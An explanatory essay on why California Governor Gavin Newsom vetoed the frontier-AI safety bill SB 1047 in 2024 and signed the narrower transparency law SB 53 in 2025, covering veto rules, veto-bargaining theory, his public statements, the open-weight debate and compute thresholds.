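# Why Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53

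## The governor's veto power and the two bills

In California, the governor can sign a bill passed by both houses of the Legislature, veto it or let it become law unsigned. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties and legal liability on developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. On 29 September 2025, he signed Senate Bill 53, a lighter law on the same subject by the same senator. He gave written reasons both times, and observers have proposed others, including campaign money, the state's dependence on the technology industry and a run for president. Nobody can observe his motives directly, so one can only compare what he did with what each explanation would lead one to expect, starting with the rules he acted under.

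Newsom, a Democrat and former mayor of San Francisco, became governor in January 2019, and his second and final term ends in January 2027. By his own count, he will have considered nearly 8,000 bills by then. Most observers think he is preparing to run for president, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026).

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, is also a Democrat from San Francisco. On 28 September 2024, the same week he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a Wiener bill unrelated to AI. It would have licensed pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers. The bill had passed the Assembly 70–0 and the Senate 38–2, CalMatters (2024) reported.

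SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law-firm summary, the main test for coverage was whether a model had cost more than $100 million to develop and had taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The models publicly available in September 2024 fell just below this threshold. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight.

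Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before using or releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies renting out computing power would have had to verify the identity of customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model. The bill would have legally protected employees who reported violations. Only the state attorney general could have sued, over violations that caused death, injury or property damage or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. Fines for some violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

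SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses catastrophic risk mainly by requiring developers to publish how they manage the risk and report serious incidents to the state. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the early bill largely protected whistleblowers, and Wiener later expanded it. The expanded version drew on a June 2025 report by experts whom Newsom had convened when he vetoed SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

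The dates and votes below for SB 1047 come from Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, and those for SB 53 come from the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener amends it substantially after advice from industry |
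| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16; the Senate then agrees, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes the early version, 37–0 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's working group publishes its final report |
| July 2025 | Wiener expands SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes it, 59–7; the Senate agrees to the final text, 29–8 |
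| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 in May 2025 came before the bill was expanded, so it does not measure support for the final text. The Senate's votes on the final texts were almost identical, 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53. The Assembly supported SB 53, the lighter bill, more strongly than it had supported SB 1047.

### Deadlines, silence and the two-thirds rule

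Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, sets the rules. A bill becomes law if the governor signs it or does nothing before the deadline. To veto a bill, he must return it with his objections to the house where it began, which enters them in its journal. California governors therefore lack the "pocket veto", which lets a US president block a bill at the end of a session by leaving it unsigned.

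The governor's deadline depends on the year, because the Legislature works in two-year sessions. In the second year, if the Legislature passes a bill before 1 September and the governor still has it on or after that date, it becomes law unless he returns it by 30 September. SB 1047 fell under this rule, and Newsom vetoed it one day before the deadline. SB 53 passed in the first year of the following session, when the governor has 30 days from the start of the autumn recess, so he had until mid-October. The bill reached him on 23 September and he signed it six days later.

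If Newsom had done nothing, SB 1047 would have become law without his signature, so he had to veto the bill to stop it. He also could not approve only part of it. A California governor may reduce or strike spending items while approving the rest of a bill, but has no such power over policy provisions, so Newsom could not have removed the shutdown requirement, for example, and signed the rest.

The Legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the members of each house, 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members, vote for the bill again. The California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), the official list of vetoes awaiting reconsideration, shows "Vote required: 27" beside each bill. Because the constitution requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting, an absent legislator helps the governor. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes, three more than an override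 requires. In the Assembly it received 48 votes, three-quarters of those cast but six short of 54, because about fifteen members did not vote. SB 53's final votes would have met both thresholds.

In practice, a bill's vote margin hardly affects whether its veto stands. CalMatters counted 189 vetoes in 2024 and found that 170 of those bills had passed both houses with more than two-thirds support. SB 1047 was among the 19 that had not. The Legislature overrode none of the 189 vetoes. Accounts differ on when it last overrode one, because some count only whole bills and others include single items of spending. In *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024), the Sacramento lobbyist Micheli dates the last override of a whole bill to July 1979, when legislators restored a measure restricting insurance sales by bank holding companies. The last override of any kind, in February 1980, concerned a single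 item of spending. Jerry Brown was governor both times. Over the next four decades, three Democratic and three Republican governors issued 8,710 vetoes without an override, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021).

The calendar made an override of SB 1047 even harder. The Legislature was already in recess, and *Considering Vetoed Bills in California* (Micheli, 2024) explains that it would have had to reconvene and vote before the session expired on 30 November. The members who took their seats on 2 December could not override vetoes from the previous session.

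Party discipline also discourages overrides. Democrats held 93 of the 120 seats when CalMatters asked why legislators put up with so many vetoes. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, answered that overrides make governors unhappy, and that unhappy governors veto more bills, especially those of the members who crossed them. Wiener said the Legislature should override vetoes now and then, but that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen". Newsom was thus the last veto player, political scientists' term for a person or body that must agree before a law can change. His veto ended SB 1047's chances of becoming law that year.

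### The veto as a bargain

The standard model of such a decision goes back to *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). One side makes an offer, and the other can accept it or keep things as they are. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) presents the version for US presidents and Congress, which also applies, with little change, to a governor and a state legislature.

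Policies lie along a line, with existing law at a point *q*. The governor has a favourite policy, his ideal point *p*, and he dislikes any other policy in proportion to its distance from *p*. Faced with a bill *b*, he compares two distances, and he signs if the bill is no farther from his ideal than existing law is:

|*b* − *p*| ≤ |*q* − *p*|

If his ideal lies above existing law, the condition holds for every bill from *q* up to 2*p* − *q*. He will accept a bill stricter than he would like, as long as it exceeds his ideal by no more than existing law falls short of it.

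The numbers in this illustration are made up, since nobody has measured Newsom's preferences. The line runs from no regulation of frontier AI to very strict regulation, with existing law at 0 and the governor's ideal at 3. He will sign anything up to 6. The first bill is at 7. He vetoes it, even though he wants more regulation than there is, because the bill is 4 away from his ideal and existing law is only 3 away. A year later, with his views unchanged, he signs a bill at 4, which is 1 away from his ideal.

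The full model also includes the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds. A governor gains nothing by vetoing a bill if that legislator would vote to override the veto. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in decades, so that legislator in effect plays no role there, and the governor's own preferred policy limits what can become law.

### Why a legislature sends a bill that the governor will veto

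If legislators had known that the governor in the illustration would sign anything up to 6, those who wanted 7 should have sent him 6. Cameron and McCarty conclude more generally that vetoes should not occur when all the players know one another's preferences. Even then, the veto power affects legislation, because legislators tailor their bills to it in advance. A veto therefore suggests that one player misjudged another's preferences, or that someone wanted the veto.

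The Legislature can act rationally and still pass a bill that the governor vetoes. Suppose its ideal is 7 and it cannot tell whether the governor will accept 7 or nothing above 6. He would sign a bill at 6, which would leave the Legislature 1 unit from its ideal. A bill at 7 would give the Legislature its ideal if he signed it, but leave it 7 units away if he vetoed it. The bill at 7 is the better choice as long as the chance of a veto is below one in seven.

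Wiener's complaint after the veto fits this account. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Wiener's office, he said he would have "welcomed this input from [the governor's] office during the legislative process". Any legislator might say that after a veto, but Wiener had already shown he would compromise by dropping a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury in August 2024. He made those concessions in response to industry objections, however, and they did not show him what the governor would accept.

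Legislators may also be thinking ahead to their next attempt, because a veto delays a bill's sponsors by a year but leaves their coalition intact. *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk* (La, 2026) reported that in September 2026 legislators again sent Newsom several proposals he had already rejected. One was nearly identical to a bill on data centers' water use that he had vetoed a year earlier, and the public had since turned against data centers.

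Some legislatures pass bills they want vetoed. In what Cameron and McCarty call the blame game, a legislature sends the executive a bill to make him look extreme to voters when he vetoes it. This is most plausible when rival parties control the two branches, but Democrats controlled both in Sacramento. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that legislators are glad to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it themselves. If some members did this with SB 1047, fewer than the 48 who voted for it in the Assembly wanted it to become law.

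The governor can look ahead too. Cameron and McCarty show that an executive whose limits are uncertain may veto a bill that he prefers to existing law, to seem tougher than he is and get a better offer. If the governor's ideal on the same illustrative scale is 4 instead of 3, a bill at 7 is 3 away from him and existing law is 4 away. He would sign the bill if this were his only chance. But he might expect that a veto could bring him a bill at exactly 4 next year. Leaving aside the disadvantages of waiting, he does better to veto if he thinks the chance of getting that bill is above one in four.

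This tactic is safest with important bills. Cameron argues in *Veto Bargaining*, as he and McCarty summarise it, that such bills have powerful advocates who bring them back after a defeat, whereas a minor bill may vanish from the agenda. SB 1047 had such advocates, and Newsom had two more legislative years left. But the theory fits only partly, because it predicts that important bills return with smaller concessions, and SB 53 conceded a great deal.

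### Four explanations and what each predicts

The model does not explain where an ideal point comes from. The governor's may have been 3 because he sincerely believed that stricter rules would damage research, because his donors would tolerate no more, or because a presidential candidate could defend that position to voters in other states. In each case, he would veto the bill at 7 and sign the one at 4. Working backwards from those decisions does not help much either. In the illustration, signing at 4 means that his ideal point was at least 2, and vetoing at 7 means that it was at most 3.5. Even this range assumes that the veto was not tactical and that his ideal point did not change during a year in which national politics changed a good deal.

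Placing the bills on a single line from mild to strict is also a simplification. SB 1047 relied on liability, audits and shutdown requirements, while SB 53 relies on disclosure, and a governor might accept a strict rule of one kind but reject a mild rule of another. There are four main explanations for the two decisions, and choosing between them requires evidence beyond the decisions themselves.

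The simplest explanation is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for the reasons he gave. He objected to the bill's design, above all that it selected models by their size and cost regardless of how people use them. If so, SB 53, which he signed a year later, should lack the features he criticised. Readers can check this by comparing the veto message with the text of SB 53.

A less flattering explanation is that he served an industry whose companies and executives fund campaigns and whose fortunes add to the state's income-tax receipts. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", but her group sponsored SB 1047 and is hardly neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reports that Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, but so did several Democratic members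 of Congress, while Elon Musk supported it. Two large companies' opposition to one bill is weak evidence for this explanation. If it is right, Newsom should, across all the AI bills, veto those the big companies fight and sign those they can accept, whether or not the bills are well designed.

Talk that Newsom was moderating his record for a presidential run predates SB 1047. The American Prospect (2023) mentioned it in October 2023, but the veto figures it gave were ordinary. Newsom had vetoed 14% of the bills that reached him in 2022, and California's governors had vetoed at least 10% every year since 2004 except 2021, when he vetoed just under 8%. In 2024 he vetoed 15.7%, against a recent average of 15%, according to CalMatters. These rates show no sign of presidential ambition, so any evidence of it would have to come from which bills he vetoed and when. A governor protecting a national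 candidacy would be expected to follow national opinion. If voters across the country grew more worried about AI, he would be expected to accept measures he had once refused, even if their design and the industry's view of them had not changed.

The remaining explanation is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as a tactic to shape its successor. If so, his office should have promptly started work on a replacement and given Wiener the terms that Wiener says he never heard in 2024. Newsom did enlist outside experts on the day of the veto, but this is weak evidence of a tactic, since a governor who sincerely doubted the bill's design might have done the same. Better evidence would be some sign that he preferred SB 1047 to no law at all, like the governor in the illustration whose ideal is 4.

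More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A governor can dislike a bill's design, hear the same complaint from his donors and notice that it appeals to a national audience, and he may not know which of these weighed most. All four explanations are compatible with his signing SB 53, so the signature alone is not evidence for one over the others. They lead to different predictions about other cases, such as a bill that meets his stated objections but that the industry still opposes.

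## What Newsom said in public before each decision

Newsom spoke publicly about AI regulation several times before he vetoed SB 1047, and again in the weeks before he signed SB 53. Some of these remarks came months before his official messages, so they help test the suspicion that he decided first and found his reasons later. They are weaker evidence of what he weighed in private, because he was usually speaking to people he had reason to please.

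### Warnings in May and August 2024

On 29 May 2024, eight days after the Senate passed SB 1047, Newsom and two universities held a summit on generative AI (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit*, 2024). He moderated a conversation between Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. According to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*, he said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". PYMNTS reported that he also said California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "the shiny object". But he conceded that it made a difference when a technology's inventors were asking for regulation.

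Both guests made arguments that came up again in September. Li criticised a pending bill that covered models based on their size, which she feared would hurt small developers and protect large ones. Courthouse News did not name the bill, but the description fits SB 1047. She also called human extinction more science fiction than reality, and considered disinformation, bias and loss of privacy much more real. Chayes argued that AI should be open source so anyone could use and examine it. Newsom had therefore heard academics make the main objections to SB 1047 in public four months before the veto. Li later joined the experts he enlisted on the day of the veto.

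In an August interview, Newsom cited his 2013 book *Citizenville* as an example of his approach to technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. The book opens with a visit from Estonia's president when Newsom was mayor of San Francisco. Newsom was eager to show off a scheme for paying parking meters by phone, but learned that Estonia had had one for years. He concluded that governments adopt technology too slowly, which has little to do with how they should regulate the companies that make it. The newspaper also traces his interest in politics partly to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop, which suggests that his impatience with clumsy regulation long predates the AI bills.

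### The conversation at Dreamforce

Newsom made his fullest public comments on SB 1047 on 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference. Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive and godfather to Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *TODAY* (2024), a press notice, projected more than 40,000 attendees and listed AI, climate change and California's business climate as topics. Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in election advertising on stage, and admitted that doing so was a bit of a "stunt".

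Newsom said he had spent a couple of years looking for regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made that difficult because of its outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) takes these quotations from TechCrunch's report of the event. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying of the state's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He feared that "signing wrong bills" over a few years would hurt California's competitiveness, which is a milder concern than the claim that SB 1047 alone would drive the industry away.

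Newsom called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical". The ones he signed that day dealt with particular uses of AI, such as fake campaign advertisements and digital copies of actors, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated a model's developer before anyone had used the model. The remark resembles the main objection in his veto message, but none of these reports quotes him criticising size-based thresholds that day.

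Newsom also asked which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, roughly the harms people had already seen and those they predicted. Deepfakes were a demonstrable risk. He said that a doctored video of Vice President Kamala Harris, which Elon Musk had promoted on X, had prompted him to sign the election bills. SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical risks, since it covered models that mostly did not exist yet and disasters that had not happened. Waiting for proof of such risks would mean waiting until a disaster had killed people.

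The distinction also counts against his own worry about a chilling effect on open-source AI. That effect was as hypothetical as the catastrophes, because the bill was not in force and nobody could point to a release it had prevented. Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Meta and many startups said they would stop building AI or leave the state if they were liable for what other people did with their programs. These threats are some evidence of a chilling effect, but they came from companies that wanted a veto.

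Other remarks that day were more favourable to regulation. Newsom told Benioff's audience that he felt "a deep sense of responsibility to address some of those more extreme concerns", which he said even the technology's biggest promoters shared. He said this left him in "a difficult place to land". He complained that the federal government had failed to regulate AI. Lee reported in *Gov. Newsom signs AI-related bills regulating Hollywood actor replicas and deep fakes* that Newsom then qualified this by saying the state should avoid "overcompensating for anxieties that may never materialize".

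A governor risks little by telling a hall full of technology workers that he wants their industry to keep its lead, and he might say it whatever his motives. The line about extreme concerns is better evidence of his views, since that audience was less keen to hear it. But reporters were also in the room, and Salesforce put the conversation online the same evening, so he was also speaking to the unions that wanted him to regulate AI.

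Wiener told a press conference that day that Newsom's general statements, in favour of both innovation and regulation, matched his own views and his bill. Wiener had an interest in saying so, but he was right that wanting balance did not commit Newsom to a veto. Newsom's comments about chilling effects and surgical bills were more specific, and the Chronicle took them as a hint of what he might do.

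### Would SB 1047 have chilled open-source AI?

In law, a chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal consequences. Opponents of SB 1047 had been using the phrase for months. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned in a letter of a "downstream chilling effect" and of harm to open-source development. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill repeated the passage almost word for word.

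Newsom used the same phrase as investors, but this does not show that he took his opinion from them. Lawyers use the phrase routinely, and people with less money at stake shared the concern about open source. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open-source software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported his goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

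The argument is about open-weight models, which people often loosely call open source. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a journalist's analysis of the July 2024 draft, explains how the bill might have discouraged developers from publishing weights.

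The bill's duties covered a model's derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions, as well as the original. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot do this once it has published the weights. Other people can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, and researchers have found that this easily removes its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or bomb-making. The developer would therefore face a liability risk it could not control. When a law has several possible readings and some could cost millions of dollars, a careful lawyer will advise the company to keep the weights private. Startups and academics who cannot afford to train large models would then have fewer good ones to build on and study, and research would suffer.

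Each step is plausible, but the argument applies only to models the bill covers. The table uses the definitions that would have applied until 2027, as given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text.

| What someone does | Who has duties under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Trains a model for $100 million or less, or with 10²⁶ operations or fewer | Nobody |
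| Trains a model above both limits | The developer |
| Fine-tunes such a model for $10 million or less, or with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The original developer only |
| Fine-tunes such a model for more than $10 million and with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The fine-tuner too, as developer of a new covered model |

SB 1047 would have exempted most of the open-source community. A university laboratory could have downloaded the largest open model in the world and spent $1 million modifying it without taking on any duties under the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, stressed that developers below the thresholds were exempt from everything except some whistleblower protections, and that only a new law could change this. Even Meta's Llama 3.1, by far the most powerful open-weight model when it came out in July 2024, would have been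 exempt, because Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 38% of the threshold.

The remaining effect is indirect, through the few companies that could afford to train a model above the threshold and might want to publish its weights. Meta was the obvious example, and its next generation of models could easily have exceeded the threshold. The argument still has some force here, but less than it had in July. The July draft required a safety policy that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. The final bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to shut down models that other people had downloaded.

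The final text nevertheless prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or enable critical harm. It was unclear how a court would apply that to weights that can't be recalled once released. The definition of a derivative added to the uncertainty. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications a criminal would be most likely to make. Yet other clauses required developers to assess the risks of any later modification, including the removal of safeguards. A cautious company would probably have assumed the stricter reading.

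Understanding AI also raises the opposite possibility, that the bill might have ended up applying to hardly any models, because computing power gets cheaper every year and $100 million buys an ever more capable model. In that case the bill would have done little to discourage AI development or prevent harm.

People also disagree about whether fewer open releases would have been bad. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped companies from releasing a model, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". The journalist countered that someone can turn a truck into a bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel, but a law requiring manufacturers to certify that nobody would do so might amount to a ban on trucks. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the largest models are, a question Newsom had raised at Dreamforce but did not answer.

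His worry was therefore exaggerated unless he meant only a handful of future models from Meta and similar companies, in which case it was reasonable. Meta shared the worry. Many startups built their products on its Llama models, and it held events in San Francisco to rally them against the bill. Newsom's remark is equally consistent with concern about research and with having listened to Meta.

### The backstage debate and the last caller

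On the day of the Dreamforce conversation, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that he had not decided whether to sign SB 1047. He said two AI leaders, whom he would not name, had argued about the bill in front of him in the green room. One told him "absolutely" to sign it and the other "absolutely not". "Honestly, I take advantage of opportunities like this," he said. He also said that day that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he was not sure many of the people with feelings about it had read it. He told the newspaper it was a rare kind of bill whose outcome depended on how persuasive the last person on the phone was.

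Lee's article about the interview says Newsom did not discuss SB 1047 on stage. Lee was probably mistaken, since the Chronicle, Bloomberg and TechCrunch all quote Newsom discussing the bill there, and their accounts agree.

Newsom may have been joking when he made the comment about the last caller. He also had a reason to seem undecided whatever he thought, because neither side had much cause to attack him while both believed they could still win him over. If he meant the comment literally, he was close to indifferent. In the veto model, a governor whom one more phone call could sway is about equally far from the bill and from existing law, which is an odd position for someone who thinks the bill's basic design is wrong. Access to him would also have been important, and a company's chief executive can get him on the phone more easily than most citizens can.

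He also said that whatever happened to SB 1047 was "not the last word", because he wanted the state to keep revising its rules. A governor might say this whether he planned to veto the bill and ask for a better one or to sign it and amend it later, so it is weak evidence that the veto was tactical.

### Before SB 53

Newsom kept warning against over-regulation after the veto. Before he signed SB 53, he wrote to the California Privacy Protection Agency and urged it to scale back proposed rules on automated decision-making, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

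In 2025, though, Newsom's public statements on AI increasingly attacked Republicans in Washington. When his expert group published its report in June, his office announced it under the heading *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). On 18 September, five days after the Legislature finished with SB 53, congressional Republicans held a hearing on what they called the "Californication" of AI. His office's response, *Californication of AI* (2025), said the state was balancing its work on AI with "commonsense laws" and quoted Newsom calling members of Congress "impotent". Much of the statement celebrates the industry, noting that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California and quoting investors who praise the state. It also lists laws against deepfakes and robocall scams, but does not mention SB 53.

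Newsom signalled his decision on 24 September, the day after SB 53 reached him, in a conversation with Bill Clinton at the Clinton Global Initiative conference in New York. They discussed AI from 18:13 to 21:07 in the recording, which Newsom released on his podcast, *This is Gavin Newsom*, as *And, This Is How To Solve The Climate Crisis With President Clinton*. He said that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance", and that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry". He added that the state was not doing things to the companies, but not necessarily for them either.

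Newsom did not name the bill, and his office declined to say which one he meant, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). He almost certainly meant SB 53. Russell interpreted his remarks that way in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom says he will sign AI regulation*, and Newsom described SB 53 in the same terms on the day he signed it, according to Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*.

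Newsom told Clinton much of what he had told Benioff a year earlier. He again supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness" and wanted California to "continue to dominate". This time he also spoke of AI's "peril and the legitimate concerns people have", and attributed a "let it rip" attitude to David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Press accounts of the conversation with Clinton don't mention a chilling effect or a division of risks into demonstrable and hypothetical.

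The repetition suggests that his general outlook had changed little and that he saw the two bills differently. His claim to have worked with the industry without submitting to it is harder to assess. Government Technology's *Newsom Vows to Sign AI Bill, Other Tech Bills Await Action* reports that OpenAI and Meta were still objecting to SB 53 that week, which supports his claim that he had not submitted. But a governor about to sign a bill regulating a powerful industry would want to sound independent of it whether or not he was.

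Newsom's new emphasis may reflect a change of mind or only a change of audience. He spoke first at Dreamforce, a technology company's conference in San Francisco, and later in New York as the guest of a Democratic former president, before people likely to enjoy criticism of Trump's advisers. He could have stressed the dangers of over-regulation to the first audience and the dangers of AI to the second without changing his views.

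The timing of Newsom's remarks is more informative than their tone. In 2024, he said he was still undecided almost three weeks after the Legislature had passed SB 1047. In 2025, he endorsed SB 53 within two weeks of its passage and a day after it reached his desk. He probably knew what was in SB 53 and was satisfied with it before the Legislature voted. That would fit Wiener's complaint that in 2024 the governor's office had not told him what it wanted.

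## The veto message and its case against size-based thresholds

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he explained his objections in a three-page letter to the state Senate, the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on how much computation and money had gone into them, while he thought the state should look at the risks a system poses.

He agreed with the bill's supporters on most other points. Like Wiener, he thought California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "bad actors" should face severe, enforceable consequences. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, or that states had no role in addressing national security risks. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

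These concessions meant Newsom could not use two arguments that other opponents of the bill had made. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, wanted the federal government to handle the issue, according to KQED's *California Blinks*, and others called the catastrophic risks science fiction. His case against the bill therefore depends mostly on the threshold.

### How the threshold worked

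The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed safety duties on the developer of a new model only if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost counted only the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices, and left out salaries and data.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate how many operations one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. They put the cost at roughly $70 million, assuming a low rental price. At that price, a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations would have met the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, so the bill would have started to apply at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

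The cost test would have grown more important with time. Legislators added it to keep small companies from falling under the law just because computing power keeps getting cheaper, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million would pay for nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations about two years after the veto, and nearly 6 × 10²⁶ two years after that.

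From 2027 a state agency would have revised the operation count every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Among other factors, it would have had to consider how much computation had gone into models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. But it could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law by raising the count, but lowering it would not have brought in any model that was cheap to train. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes a more flexible earlier draft, with a second way to cover a model that depended on what one could reasonably expect of it as well as on the count.

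### Newsom's argument and two test cases

Newsom argued that a model's size does not show how dangerous it is, because smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so. A law that covers only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large systems even when they performed the most basic functions. He wrote that the Legislature's solution was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

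Newsom's office issued the letter with a press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The release quotes only the letter's passage about how people deploy a system, which suggests that his office saw this as the main argument.

SB 1047 would have covered a hypothetical general language model that a retailer uses to answer customers' questions about deliveries, but exempted a hypothetical biology model trained on protein and gene sequences. Suppose the language model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the biology model takes 10²⁴, a hundredth of the bill's limit. At Heim and Koessler's price, the computing power would cost $210 million for the language model and about $700,000 for the biology model.

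The biology model supports Newsom's claim. Such a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. ESM3, a real model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, reports that biology models seem to gain only modestly or inconsistently from scale, probably because they are limited more by data than by computing power. If so, an operation count is a poorer guide to their danger than to a language model's. Many biological design tools also need only modest computing power, according to a seminar presentation by ACHS (2026).

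Seven months before the veto, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already listed small specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of regulating AI through computing power. Newsom claimed only that such models "may emerge", and two years later the worst of them are still largely a prediction. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND report, said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. By the distinction Newsom had drawn at Dreamforce, small models were a hypothetical risk, like the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

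Large language models and small biology models can also be dangerous in combination. AI agents built on general language models can already choose and operate some biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). SB 1047 would have covered this case through the large model, because its definition of critical harm included harm from a covered model combined with other software, as long as the covered model contributed materially. The bill would therefore have protected somewhat against misuse of small biology models, but not against an expert who could use one without a large model's help.

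Newsom also claimed that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, but he offered no evidence that people would react this way. They might, if those who had heard of the law stopped worrying about models it did not cover. But the same could happen with almost any partial law, including the 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, most of which deal with one kind of harm or one kind of use. The veto left both the biology model and the language model outside the bill's duties, while the bill would have covered the language model.

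A better version of the argument is that legislators who have just passed a law on a subject may not want to return to it soon, so a bad first law could delay a good second one. That is plausible, but Wiener had been amending SB 1047 for months, and the bill provided for yearly updates.

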